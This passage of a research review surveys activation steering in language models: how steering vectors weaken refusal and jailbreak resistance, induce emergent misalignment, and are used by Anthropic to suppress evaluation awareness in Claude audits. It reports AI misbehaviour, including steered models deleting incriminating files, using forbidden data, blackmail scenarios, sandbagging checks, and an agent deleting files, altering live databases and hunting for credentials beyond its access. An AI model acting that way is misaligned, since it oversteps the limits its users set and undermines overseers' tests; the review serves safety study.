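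Across five models with 8 to 106 billion weights, steering cut the success rate of attacks not used to make the vectors from 21–100 per cent to 0–17 per cent. The models kept 93 to 100 per cent of their performance on harmless tasks, but lost more when they had to reason about the steered text. In the two models studied most closely, steering cut the success rate of an attacker who adapted to the defence from about 70 per cent to roughly a quarter of that. The method was weaker when the attacker changed only a detail of a legitimate action, such as the recipient of a payment, resisting 13 of 18 such attempts.

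These are the best results for a single fixed vector on varied prompts, and they come from decisions in agent tasks rather than questions about attitudes. Screening may be one reason for them. Another may be that the software already tracks which tokens came from a tool, so the method can leave the user's own instructions alone without a classifier that might make mistakes. A developer controlling refusals or tool calls usually can't separate tokens this way.

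If the tests check individual decisions as well as averages, screening can show that a vector is weak, damages the model or pushes too many prompts the wrong way. But it cannot make every behaviour steerable. If Braun is right that some behaviours do not follow a single direction, every candidate vector for them will fail, and the developer will need a more flexible intervention or fine-tuning.

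## Harm to safeguards the vector was not meant to touch

Screening a vector protects only the behaviours a developer thinks to test. A vector meant to stop a model refusing harmless questions, or to make it more open-minded, may also make the model easier to trick into helping with something dangerous.

### Three kinds of specificity

An intervention is specific if it changes the intended behaviour and nothing else. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity. General specificity means the intervention preserves unrelated abilities such as fluency, knowledge and mathematics. Control specificity means it preserves closely related behaviours, so a model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests still refuses harmful ones. Robust specificity means it preserves those behaviours even when the inputs change, for example when a jailbreak disguises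 the harmful request. Of the 12 earlier papers reviewed, eight tested the first kind, two tested the second at least in part, and none tested the third.

Goyal and Daumé used five steering methods to reduce over-refusal in four chat models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They made each vector from 256 examples, and included harmful requests paired with refusals so that the steered models would still refuse such requests. They tested resistance to jailbreaks by combining 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts. The table gives their results before and after steering with difference-of-means vectors.

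| Model | Harmless but suspicious requests answered | Correct on MMLU | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies to disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92% | 55 → 48% | 97 → 93% | 55 → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 94% | 62 → 59% | 88 → 86% | 60 → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100% | 49 → 50% | 95 → 87% | 92 → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81% | 29 → 29% | 92 → 96% | 60 → 44% |

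Only one of the five methods, a trained vector in Qwen, caused a statistically significant loss of general ability, although a 500-question test can easily miss a loss of a few points. The share of safe replies to openly harmful requests fell by at most 10 percentage points, and most of the changes were not statistically significant. But the share of safe replies to disguised harmful requests fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model.

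Including refusals of harmful requests in the training examples did little to preserve jailbreak resistance, which fell by similar amounts when Goyal and Daumé left them out. Partial orthogonalisation, one of the five methods, computes one direction for needless refusals and another for justified ones, subtracts some of the second from the first, and ablates what remains. With this method, the rate of safe replies to openly harmful requests changed by between −3 and +5 points, but the rate for disguised requests still fell by 9 to 25 points.

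Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations along their two main axes of variation and found disguised harmful requests close to harmless ones. This suggests that a vector that encourages answers to harmless requests would also encourage answers to disguised harmful ones. The evidence is limited because the plot shows only two of thousands of dimensions, but the threshold account of refusal leads to the same expectation. A moderate push would take many disguised requests below the threshold because they start close to it, while openly harmful requests start far enough above it to stay there. Any method that makes a model more likely to answer in general could have this effect, including fine-tuning, which Goyal and Daumé did not test.

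They found the same pattern in a second task, where they steered models to answer from a supplied passage rather than from memory. A passage might name the wrong winner of the 1994 American college basketball championship, for instance, and the steered model should repeat that name. In Llama 3.1 8B, a difference-of-means vector raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 35 to 52 per cent. Accuracy without any passage barely changed, falling from 49 to 48 per cent. But when the passage was about a related but irrelevant fact, such as the winner in 1996, accuracy fell from 46 to 25 per cent. The vector made the model rely more on any passage it received. Accuracy with irrelevant passages fell in every model with every method, by 10 to 25 points.

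### How one direction moves another

A steering vector can affect a safeguard directly if its direction overlaps with the safeguard's. Suppose r = (1, 0) is a refusal direction and v = (0.3, 0.954) is a direction for some other trait. Both have a length of 1, so the cosine between them is their dot product, 0.3. A push of strength 10 along v adds (3, 9.54) to the activation, which moves it 3 units towards refusal. If the cosine were −0.3, a push of the same strength would move it 3 units away from refusal.

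Suppose also that the model refuses any request whose component along r is above 4. An openly harmful request has a component of 9, and a disguised one has a component of 6. Steering along a direction whose cosine with r is −0.3 lowers these components to 6 and 3, so the model still refuses the first request but now answers the second.

An obvious remedy is to remove the overlap from the vector before using it:

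v′ = v − (v · r)r = (0.3, 0.954) − 0.3 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.954)

A push of strength 10 along v′ doesn't change the component along r but still moves the activation 9.1 units along v. If overlap with a single direction were the only problem, a developer could remove the side effect and lose only 9 per cent of the intended push.

### An audit of vectors made for other purposes

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether this happens in practice. They used contrastive activation addition to make vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), openness and a preference for immediate rewards. None of the traits was explicitly about refusal. They then steered six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 32 billion weights, and gave them 100 harmful requests.

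On plain requests, steering usually changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. When the prompt also contained a simple jailbreak, the changes were much larger, with rises of up to 57 points and falls of up to 50. As one might expect, vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made the models comply more. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them comply less, which is harder to explain by what the vector represents.

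Overlap with the refusal direction predicted these effects well. For each vector, Li and colleagues computed its cosine with a refusal direction found using Arditi and colleagues' 2024 method, and measured how quickly the share of harmful answers rose with steering strength. Under one type of jailbreak, the correlation between the cosine and this rate ranged from −0.92 to −0.95 in the five larger models. Steering weakened the safeguard when the vector pointed away from refusal and strengthened it when the vector pointed towards refusal. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed this relationship only under the other jailbreak and on plain requests.

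Each correlation comes from only nine vectors, so one or two extreme vectors could strongly affect it. To test the cause more directly, Li and colleagues removed the overlap from each vector, as in the example. This typically reduced the average change in harmful answers by only 15 to 25 per cent. In Qwen2.5 14B, for instance, the average change under one jailbreak fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

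The overlap therefore causes some of the damage, but most of the damage remains after the overlap is removed. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, so the vector can still affect the others after one is removed. This would fit the finding that ablating one safety direction leaves other kinds of refusal partly intact. Later layers may also turn the rest of the vector back into a push along the refusal direction. In either case, the cosine could be a good indicator of which vectors are dangerous even if it doesn't measure everything that makes them dangerous.

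The vectors that made models safer could also make them refuse harmless requests. In the Qwen models, Li and colleagues compared a vector that pointed towards refusal with one that pointed away from it. As they increased the strength, the share of harmless requests refused rose sharply with the first vector and fell with the second.

### Why a small overlap is no guarantee

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, give developers good reason not to accept a vector as safe just because its cosine shows that it is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. They measured 67 behaviours in two Gemma models and one Qwen model, from conciseness and empathy to detecting harmful intent. They found vectors that reliably changed 47 to 52 of these, depending on the model. They steered with each vector at five strengths on up to 96 prompts, and had another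 language model rate every reply for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

Steering one behaviour significantly changed an average of 22 to 33 others, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on the rating scale. Random directions changed ratings by only about 0.007 points. Much of the variation followed one pattern, in which replies became fuller or terser, but roughly half of the significant side effects stayed largely the same after Ong and colleagues removed that pattern from the data.

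Some pairs of behaviours affected each other in opposite ways. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity cannot predict this difference, because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered.

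Such results are possible because the direction that causes a behaviour need not be the one that later layers use to measure it. Suppose that adding (1, 0) steers towards A and adding (0, 1) steers towards B, while later layers compute the two behaviours from an activation (x, y) as follows:

A = x − 0.5y

B = y + 0.5x

The two steering directions are perpendicular, but steering by 1 towards A raises B by 0.5, and steering by 1 towards B lowers A by 0.5.

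Across the three models, the best of several similarity measures explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. In Gemma-3-4B, the correlation between a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal ranged from 0.01 to 0.24, depending on how Ong and colleagues computed it.

This appears to contradict the audit, where the correlations were above 0.9 in size, but the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues used nine vectors, several of which clearly opposed or favoured refusal, and often used jailbreaks that brought requests close to the threshold. Ong and colleagues used many more vectors and mostly ordinary prompts, which a model is unlikely to refuse. So a vector that clearly points away from refusal is probably a bad sign, but a cosine near zero does not show that a vector is safe.

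Ong and colleagues propose a better way to forecast side effects without steering the model. They used ordinary replies to learn a linear map from activations at the steered layer to activations a few layers later, and a probe for each behaviour at the later layer. To predict whether steering would increase or decrease a behaviour, they passed the steering vector through the map and then through that behaviour's probe. Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68 to 78 per cent of cases. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50 to 58 per cent. The method could help a developer decide what to test first, but it could not replace the tests, because about a quarter of these predictions were wrong.

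Another approach is to steer in a less disruptive way. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes COAST, which takes a steering direction and a target for how closely the activation should align with it. The method then searches for the least disruptive change that meets the target, using data on how activations normally vary to estimate which directions would disrupt the model most if changed. A change with low average disruption may still weaken one safeguard, so a developer would have to test refusal separately.

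### SteeringSafety

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 18 datasets that covers nine areas of safety, including refusal, bias, made-up answers, reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation. They steered three models to refuse less, make up fewer answers or show less bias, and measured the effect on all the other areas. One of the tests for made-up answers leaves out the information needed to answer, so the model has to abstain.

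They call the unintended change entanglement and compute it as a root mean square:

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before steering)²)

If steering changes three other scores by 0, 0 and 12 points, the entanglement is √(144 ÷ 3), or about 6.9 points. Squaring makes improvements count as much as losses, so a vector with high entanglement is imprecise but not necessarily harmful.

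All five steering methods had substantial side effects. Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, by more than 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Reasoning changed by less than 2 points, so testing only reasoning would miss most of the side effects.

The worst result was a 76 per cent decline in a social behaviour. Removing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26 per cent, with severe losses in Llama and almost none in Qwen. Steering against made-up answers shifted political opinions to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama, and the largest shift in each model exceeded 20 per cent. The same intervention can have opposite effects in two models, so a developer cannot rely on tests of a different model.

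Siu and colleagues tested removing refusal but not adding it, because adding it is known to make models refuse almost everything. The benchmark therefore does not show how a carefully limited increase in refusals would affect the other areas.

Siu and colleagues also tested whether a steering condition like the one in CAST limits the damage. Such a condition restricts which prompts a vector affects, but doesn't reduce the vector's side effects on those prompts. For removing refusal, the condition kept the full effect while bringing entanglement close to the level of a more cautious setting. It worked less well for bias, because the test questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the condition, so steering switched on wrongly. Even with the condition, steering Llama against answers that contradict a supplied text left the model more biased and readier to answer harmful requests.

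### The same side effect from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also damage safeguards it was not meant to affect. Siu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on data unrelated to safety weakened models' safety, and training on human preferences made models more sycophantic. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

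Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector could cause this damage in a model that had not had the training. They used LoRA to fine-tune six models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then ran each original model and its fine-tuned version on the same coding requests and averaged the difference between their activations at each layer. They added three times this average difference to the original model's activations at two to four layers, while it processed the prompt and began its reply.

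The table shows how often each version gave a harmful and coherent answer to harmful requests, most of which had nothing to do with code. The first number in each cell comes from the 313 requests in StrongREJECT and the second from the 300 in HEx-PHI.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 / 0.3% | 11.5 / 21.7% | 18.2 / 27.0% |
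| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 / 0.0% | 13.4 / 26.3% | 19.8 / 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 / 0.0% | 19.8 / 28.7% | 23.3 / 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6 / 4.3% | 21.7 / 32.7% | 57.5 / 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 / 2.7% | 1.9 / 6.7% | 11.2 / 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 / 4.3% | 0.6 / 8.0% | 20.5 / 34.0% |

Adding the vector weakened the safeguard in every model, so a fixed change in the activations can reproduce at least part of the damage from fine-tuning. Directions from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice also made Qwen3.5-27B comply with harmful requests more often. These tests measure a narrower kind of misbehaviour than Betley and colleagues described, because they count only compliance with harmful requests, not unsolicited harmful remarks.

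Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is generally more dangerous than fine-tuning. Their comparison does not establish this, because their steering applied three times the average effect of fine-tuning. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B at other layers, applying that effect at a strength of 1 produced harmful answers to only 0.3 per cent of requests. The rate peaked at 37.4 per cent at a strength of 2.5, then fell to zero at 5, where almost all the replies were incoherent. The smaller gaps in the table may also be noise, since what appears to be the same setting in Qwen3.5-27B gave 23.3 per cent in the main StrongREJECT test and 33.6 per cent in another.

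As a control, Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure with secure code. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on this apparently harmless data still weakened the safeguard, with harmful answers to 9.9 per cent of the StrongREJECT requests and 15.0 per cent of the HEx-PHI requests. The vector from that fine-tuned model produced no harmful answers, and nearly all the replies were coherent. The vector may not have reproduced the damage because the damage varied from prompt to prompt and cancelled out in the average, or because the average difference was too small to matter even when tripled. Cao and colleagues did not scale the secure and insecure vectors to the same length, so their control cannot separate these explanations.

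## Anthropic's steering of Claude during safety audits

Before releasing a model, developers often stage situations in which it could do harm and watch what it does. This works poorly if the model treats the situation as a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. Anthropic uses steering vectors to look for this problem in Claude. It suppresses the model's internal signs of suspecting a test and checks whether Claude then behaves worse. Steering is used here to measure the model's behaviour, and users never interact with the steered model.

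Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes 100 scenarios, called honeypots, that give the model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been sharing the company's techniques with students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan may expose this, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action, such as deleting the evidence, in any of the 100 scenarios, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of them. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also said in over 80 per cent of its responses that it might be in a test, so the improvement could reflect better conduct or only better detection of tests.

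Anthropic uses the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether this appears in its written remarks or in its activations. The term implies nothing about consciousness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model remarked so often on being tested.

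### Fourteen vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used 14 vectors that it suspected of representing or supporting evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of those ten features had become more active on tests of misbehaviour during training. The remaining four vectors came from pairs of short prompts. For example, Anthropic made one by subtracting the activation at the last token of "The following is a real scenario" from the activation at the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario".

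The researchers steered against each vector at every token. They chose the strengths by trial and error to find the largest effect that left the text coherent, and excluded garbled responses. Steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests significantly less often in the honeypots, and for some vectors it also made the model misbehave. The table includes two other sets of staged scenarios.

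| Scenarios | Unsteered responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random features in the honeypots. This reduced remarks about tests less than the vectors under study did, and it caused no misaligned actions in up to 1,000 responses. The 8 per cent rate is therefore unlikely to be noise, but as the highest of 14 results it probably overstates that vector's true effect. The control is less suited to the four vectors from prompt pairs, because they varied in length while the random features had the same length as the ten chosen features. Some of the four may therefore have disturbed the model more.

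In the scenario about the students, one of the prompt-pair vectors made the model carry out its routine tasks and then delete the incriminating files. The unsteered model had refused to delete them and had not mentioned a test, so the vector may have suppressed an unstated suspicion that it was being tested. However, the steered model wrote no reasoning about the deletion, which Anthropic found unusual for this kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning.

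Anthropic also steered Claude during 50 longer audits, in which another AI model plays the other side of a conversation and tries to draw out bad behaviour. In one audit, Claude had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "DO NOT USE". It left the data out when unsteered, but when Anthropic suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, it used the data while writing that this violated the policy. Across the audits, the misbehaviour added by steering consisted of going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and Anthropic saw no sign of Claude pursuing harmful goals of its own.

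Steering affected an earlier snapshot from the same training run more strongly than the final model. With some vectors, the snapshot misbehaved in the honeypots more often than Claude Sonnet 4. This difference suggests that later training had improved the model's behavior in ways that did not depend on suspecting a test.

To test whether such features also matter without steering, Anthropic collected 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier snapshot and examined those that did not mention a test. The activity of four awareness features predicted which of these responses were misaligned, but only slightly better than chance. The features therefore seem to play some role in preventing misbehaviour even without steering, though other factors account for most of the variation.

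### Later Claude models

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some prompts that resembled honeypots, but left these out when training Claude Opus 4.5. Steering against evaluation awareness made Opus 4.5 mention tests less often, as it had with Sonnet 4.5, but hardly changed how often Opus 4.5 misbehaved. This is consistent with honeypot training having taught Sonnet 4.5 to associate good behaviour with tests. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two models differ in many other ways.

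Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, describes a more standardised method. Anthropic made four vectors from contrasting prompts and steered against them across all the model's layers. It set the strength to a tenth of the average length of an activation in the middle layer, which was roughly the highest strength that didn't make the model produce odd text. The controls were vectors from unrelated sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

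Of the four vectors, only the one that contrasted undergoing a test with having a conversation had much effect in the audits. It made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more, mainly by cooperating with users' misuse and with harmful system prompts. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5. In staged scenarios about sabotage, blackmail and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector.

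Anthropic also used steering to look for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. If awareness of being tested had led Claude Opus 4.6 to hide knowledge of biology, suppressing that awareness should have raised its score. Steering with the awareness vectors did not significantly change its accuracy on two sets of questions about laboratory work, and neither did steering with two refusal vectors.

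Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports similar results for an early version of that model. The three vectors represented recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. An automated pipeline wrote the matched prompts for each one. Suppressing any of them moderately increased misbehaviour in the audits, and the largest increase was again in cooperation with misuse. Deception rose slightly, but no response scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than an unsteered Claude Opus 4.6.

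### Suspicion that the model does not write down

A model may still treat a situation as a test after it stops mentioning tests. Anthropic checked for this in Claude Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each response in the blackmail scenario and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. Steering almost eliminated written remarks about tests. It also substantially reduced unwritten awareness, but that remained fairly common.

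This measure may overstate how much awareness remained, because one description in 50 is enough to count and such descriptions can include invented details. But if much of the awareness did remain, the lack of blackmail under steering is weak evidence of how the model would act if it believed the scenario was real.

Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap between activations and text in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They made a direction for each model from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, the direction ranked a prompt from an honesty test as more test-like than a real user's prompt over 70 per cent of the time. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to the honesty test gave no sign that the model suspected a test. The direction also predicted poorly which responses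 would mention a test. In four of the six models, its highest correlation with these mentions was below that of random directions.

Steering along the same direction nevertheless changed what the models wrote. On a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test), steering towards evaluation raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, the effect was irregular and many settings produced empty responses. Heidari and colleagues did not steer the other two models or measure whether steering changed misbehaviour. Their results still show that a vector's effect on what a model writes about being tested is a poor guide to whether the vector represents the model's own suspicion.

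Steering may not always be needed to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested. According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, most open models almost never mention being tested in scenarios of this kind. Removing instructions that ask the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated this awareness even in capable models.

### A control vector about a bookshelf

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5, a large open model. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, the team used a scenario in which the model could commit blackmail. The team steered all layers at once and tested the model's mathematics and tool calling to check that steering had not broken it.

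One control vector came from the sentences "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf". It changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector made to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to frequent remarks about being tested and no blackmail. Smith's article is an AI-generated summary that gives no exact rates, but even a rough match between the two vectors' effects is a serious problem for the method.

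Scaling may explain part of this. The two sentences about the shelf are nearly identical, so the difference between their activations is probably small, and scaling it to a standard length magnifies whatever it contains. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and only the second affects blackmail. The activations for the evaluation prompts differ by (4, 3), and those for the shelf sentences differ by (0.3, 0.4). Before scaling, the evaluation vector changes the second number more, by 3 compared with 0.4. After both are scaled to a length of 10, the vectors are (8, 6) and (6, 8), so the shelf vector changes it more.

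Steering at every layer could make the problem worse, because each added vector stays in the residual stream. If the vectors point in similar directions, ten of them, each a tenth as long as an activation, add up to about the length of a full activation.

The shelf result also shows why the choice of control vector matters. A vector of random numbers is nearly perpendicular to most directions the model uses, so it may have little effect even when a vector made from any two real sentences would have a large one. In a small replication posted in response to *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a vector about automated grading raised a model's power-seeking score from 19 to 33 and lowered its agreeableness from 77 to 62. With a vector of random numbers, the scores were 24 and 78. That rules out noise as the cause, but a vector from an unrelated pair of sentences might have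 changed the scores as much as the grading vector did.

Anthropic's controls for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview used unrelated sentences, and their effects were smaller than those of the most effective awareness vectors. But Anthropic used only "several" controls. If an awareness vector were no different from ten control vectors, it would still have the largest effect one time in eleven by chance. At least 19 controls are needed to lower that chance to one in twenty, and more if the researchers try several awareness vectors and report the strongest.

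### Whether steering reveals or disturbs

If steering works as intended, it shows how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. The best evidence that this can work comes from a model whose behaviour outside tests was already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Adding a steering vector during an evaluation made the model act as it did in ordinary use. But type hints are harmless, and a vector that reveals how a model normally writes code may affect safety behaviour in other ways.

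Alternatively, the vector may weaken the model's safeguards directly. Li and colleagues' audit showed that vectors for traits such as openness could make models much more willing to answer disguised harmful requests. In Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the largest effect was also on cooperation with misuse, so an awareness vector could be acting the same way. Anthropic thinks this is less likely for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because neither the prompt pairs nor the feature labels refer to good or bad behaviour. This is weak reassurance, because the shelf sentences do not refer to good or bad behaviour either.

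Suspicion that a request is a trick may also help a model recognise real misuse outside tests, as Anthropic acknowledges in its discussion of Claude Opus 4.6. If so, suppressing that suspicion would cause misbehaviour in the audit even if the model would have been just as suspicious, and just as safe, with a real user.

Suspecting a test does not always make a model safer. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes steering three open reasoning models towards test awareness. The size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the task, and the steered models carried out more of the harmful tasks presented as hypothetical. This may be because there is less reason to refuse when nothing in the scenario is real.

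Steering on harmful requests that the model shows no sign of treating as tests could help show whether the vector only removes suspicion of a test or weakens the model's safeguards in general. If misbehaviour rose just as much on those requests, the vector must be doing more than removing suspicion. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on financial crimes come closest to this test. The model rarely mentioned a test in those scenarios, and steering caused no misbehaviour, which is slight evidence against a general weakening of its safeguards. But the scenarios may have been unlikely to elicit misbehaviour even with weaker safeguards.

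Suspicion of being tested probably accounted for some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, since the random features had no such effect and the awareness features also had a small influence without steering. According to Smith, the institute's team thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under test, but wants more evidence. The exact rates are much less certain. A steered misbehaviour rate of 8 per cent is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, nor is it an upper limit, because steering may remove only part of the suspicion.

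### Emotion vectors and destructive actions

Anthropic also used steering to study why an early version of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took unauthorised destructive actions when it should have stopped to ask. While working as a coding agent, it might delete files without being asked, overwrite another developer's work, or change a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question.

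The researchers took real sessions from inside the company, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from there many times. They steered these continuations with a large set of vectors. The emotion vectors came from activations on stories about characters feeling each emotion, and the persona vectors came from text written by models prompted to act with different personalities. Three groups of vectors had reliable effects.

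| Vectors added | Reasoning before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas, such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" | More | Fewer |

Surprisingly, the agent was less reckless when steered toward frustration than toward positive emotions. Anthropic suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while the other two groups of vectors make it stop and think, which gives it a chance to notice the risk. This resembles Yang and colleagues' finding that steering reversed far more refusals when the model could write new reasoning. But Anthropic did not hold the reasoning fixed while steering, so the vectors may also have directly affected the choice to act.

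The same pattern appeared without steering. Activity along the positive emotion vectors was higher, and activity along the other two groups was lower, in the steps before a destructive action than in similar sessions where the model paused to reason. Anthropic describes no random-vector control for this experiment. An accidental effect like the shelf vector's could explain one odd result, but would not easily explain why vectors with related meanings had similar effects.

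Another experiment shows how hard it can be to choose the steering strength. In one session, the user asked for a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the computer for them and finally tried to read them from another program's memory. Steering against a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model use ordinary methods instead. Steering moderately towards the same feature also reduced the search for credentials, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other sessions, moderate steering towards such a feature made the bad action more common, and only stronger steering led to refusal.

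Anthropic thinks these features represent both the forbidden action and disapproval of it. Weak steering makes the action more salient, while stronger steering triggers the disapproval.

The vectors for caution look more promising for making an agent pause before it acts. But in every session used in the main experiment, the model had originally gone on to do something destructive, so pausing was always the right choice. The results do not show how often the same vectors would make an agent hesitate over harmless steps, such as deleting a file at the user's request.

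## Benchmarks against prompting and fine-tuning

Controls such as the bookshelf vector help show whether a steering effect is real, but a developer also needs to know whether prompting or fine-tuning would work better. Few steering experiments compare all three methods. Two benchmarks do so on a large scale, testing how well each method makes a model include a particular concept in its answers.

### AxBench

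*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 concepts from a public list of labels for sparse autoencoder features. A concept can be a thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, or a property of the text, such as syntax errors in code. The benchmark tests each method on two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion weights.

Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. The same examples were used to make the steering vectors and to fine-tune the models. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and this instruction was placed before each request.

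The models then answered ordinary requests. A language model acting as judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the request and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency), or 0 if any rating is 0

Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user asks for a bread recipe. A normal recipe gets 0 for the concept, 2 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency, so its overall score is 0. A fluent essay about the bridge gets 2, 0 and 2, so it also scores 0. A recipe that mentions the bridge in passing gets 1, 2 and 2, so it scores 3 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5.

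Wu and colleagues used half of the requests to choose the steering strength for each concept and the other half to test it. The table shows the average scores for concepts from layer 20 of each model.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank change to activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
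| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning, and the simple steering directions performed far worse. Only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, came close to the fine-tuned models. They count LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it edits activations and leaves the weights unchanged. They tried full fine-tuning on only 20 of the 500 concepts because training a separate model for each concept takes a lot of compute.

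The simple directions scored badly at steering even though they represented the concepts. In a separate detection test, the difference of means ranked a text containing the concept above one without it 94.2 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a language model asked to rate the texts. It was among the best methods for detection but one of the weaker ones for steering, the same mismatch that appeared with unsolvable mathematics problems and backdoors.

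Raising the steering strength lowered the relevance rating for every method. In the earlier layers, it also increased the concept's presence in the answers up to a point, then reduced it. With a difference of means, therefore, no strength produced answers that both stayed relevant and clearly expressed the concept.

The task suits prompting very well because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an easy instruction to write. Prompting also improved greatly in the larger model while LoRA got slightly worse, which suggests that the LoRA settings were poor for that model. Fine-tuning's rank is therefore less certain than the gap between prompting and the simple directions.

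### Vectors trained to imitate a prompt

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared how prompts and steering vectors change a model's activations. They ran the same answer through a model with and without the steering prompt and took the difference in activations. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

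Their method therefore learns how strongly to push at each token:

h′ = h + α × max(0, h · w + b) × z

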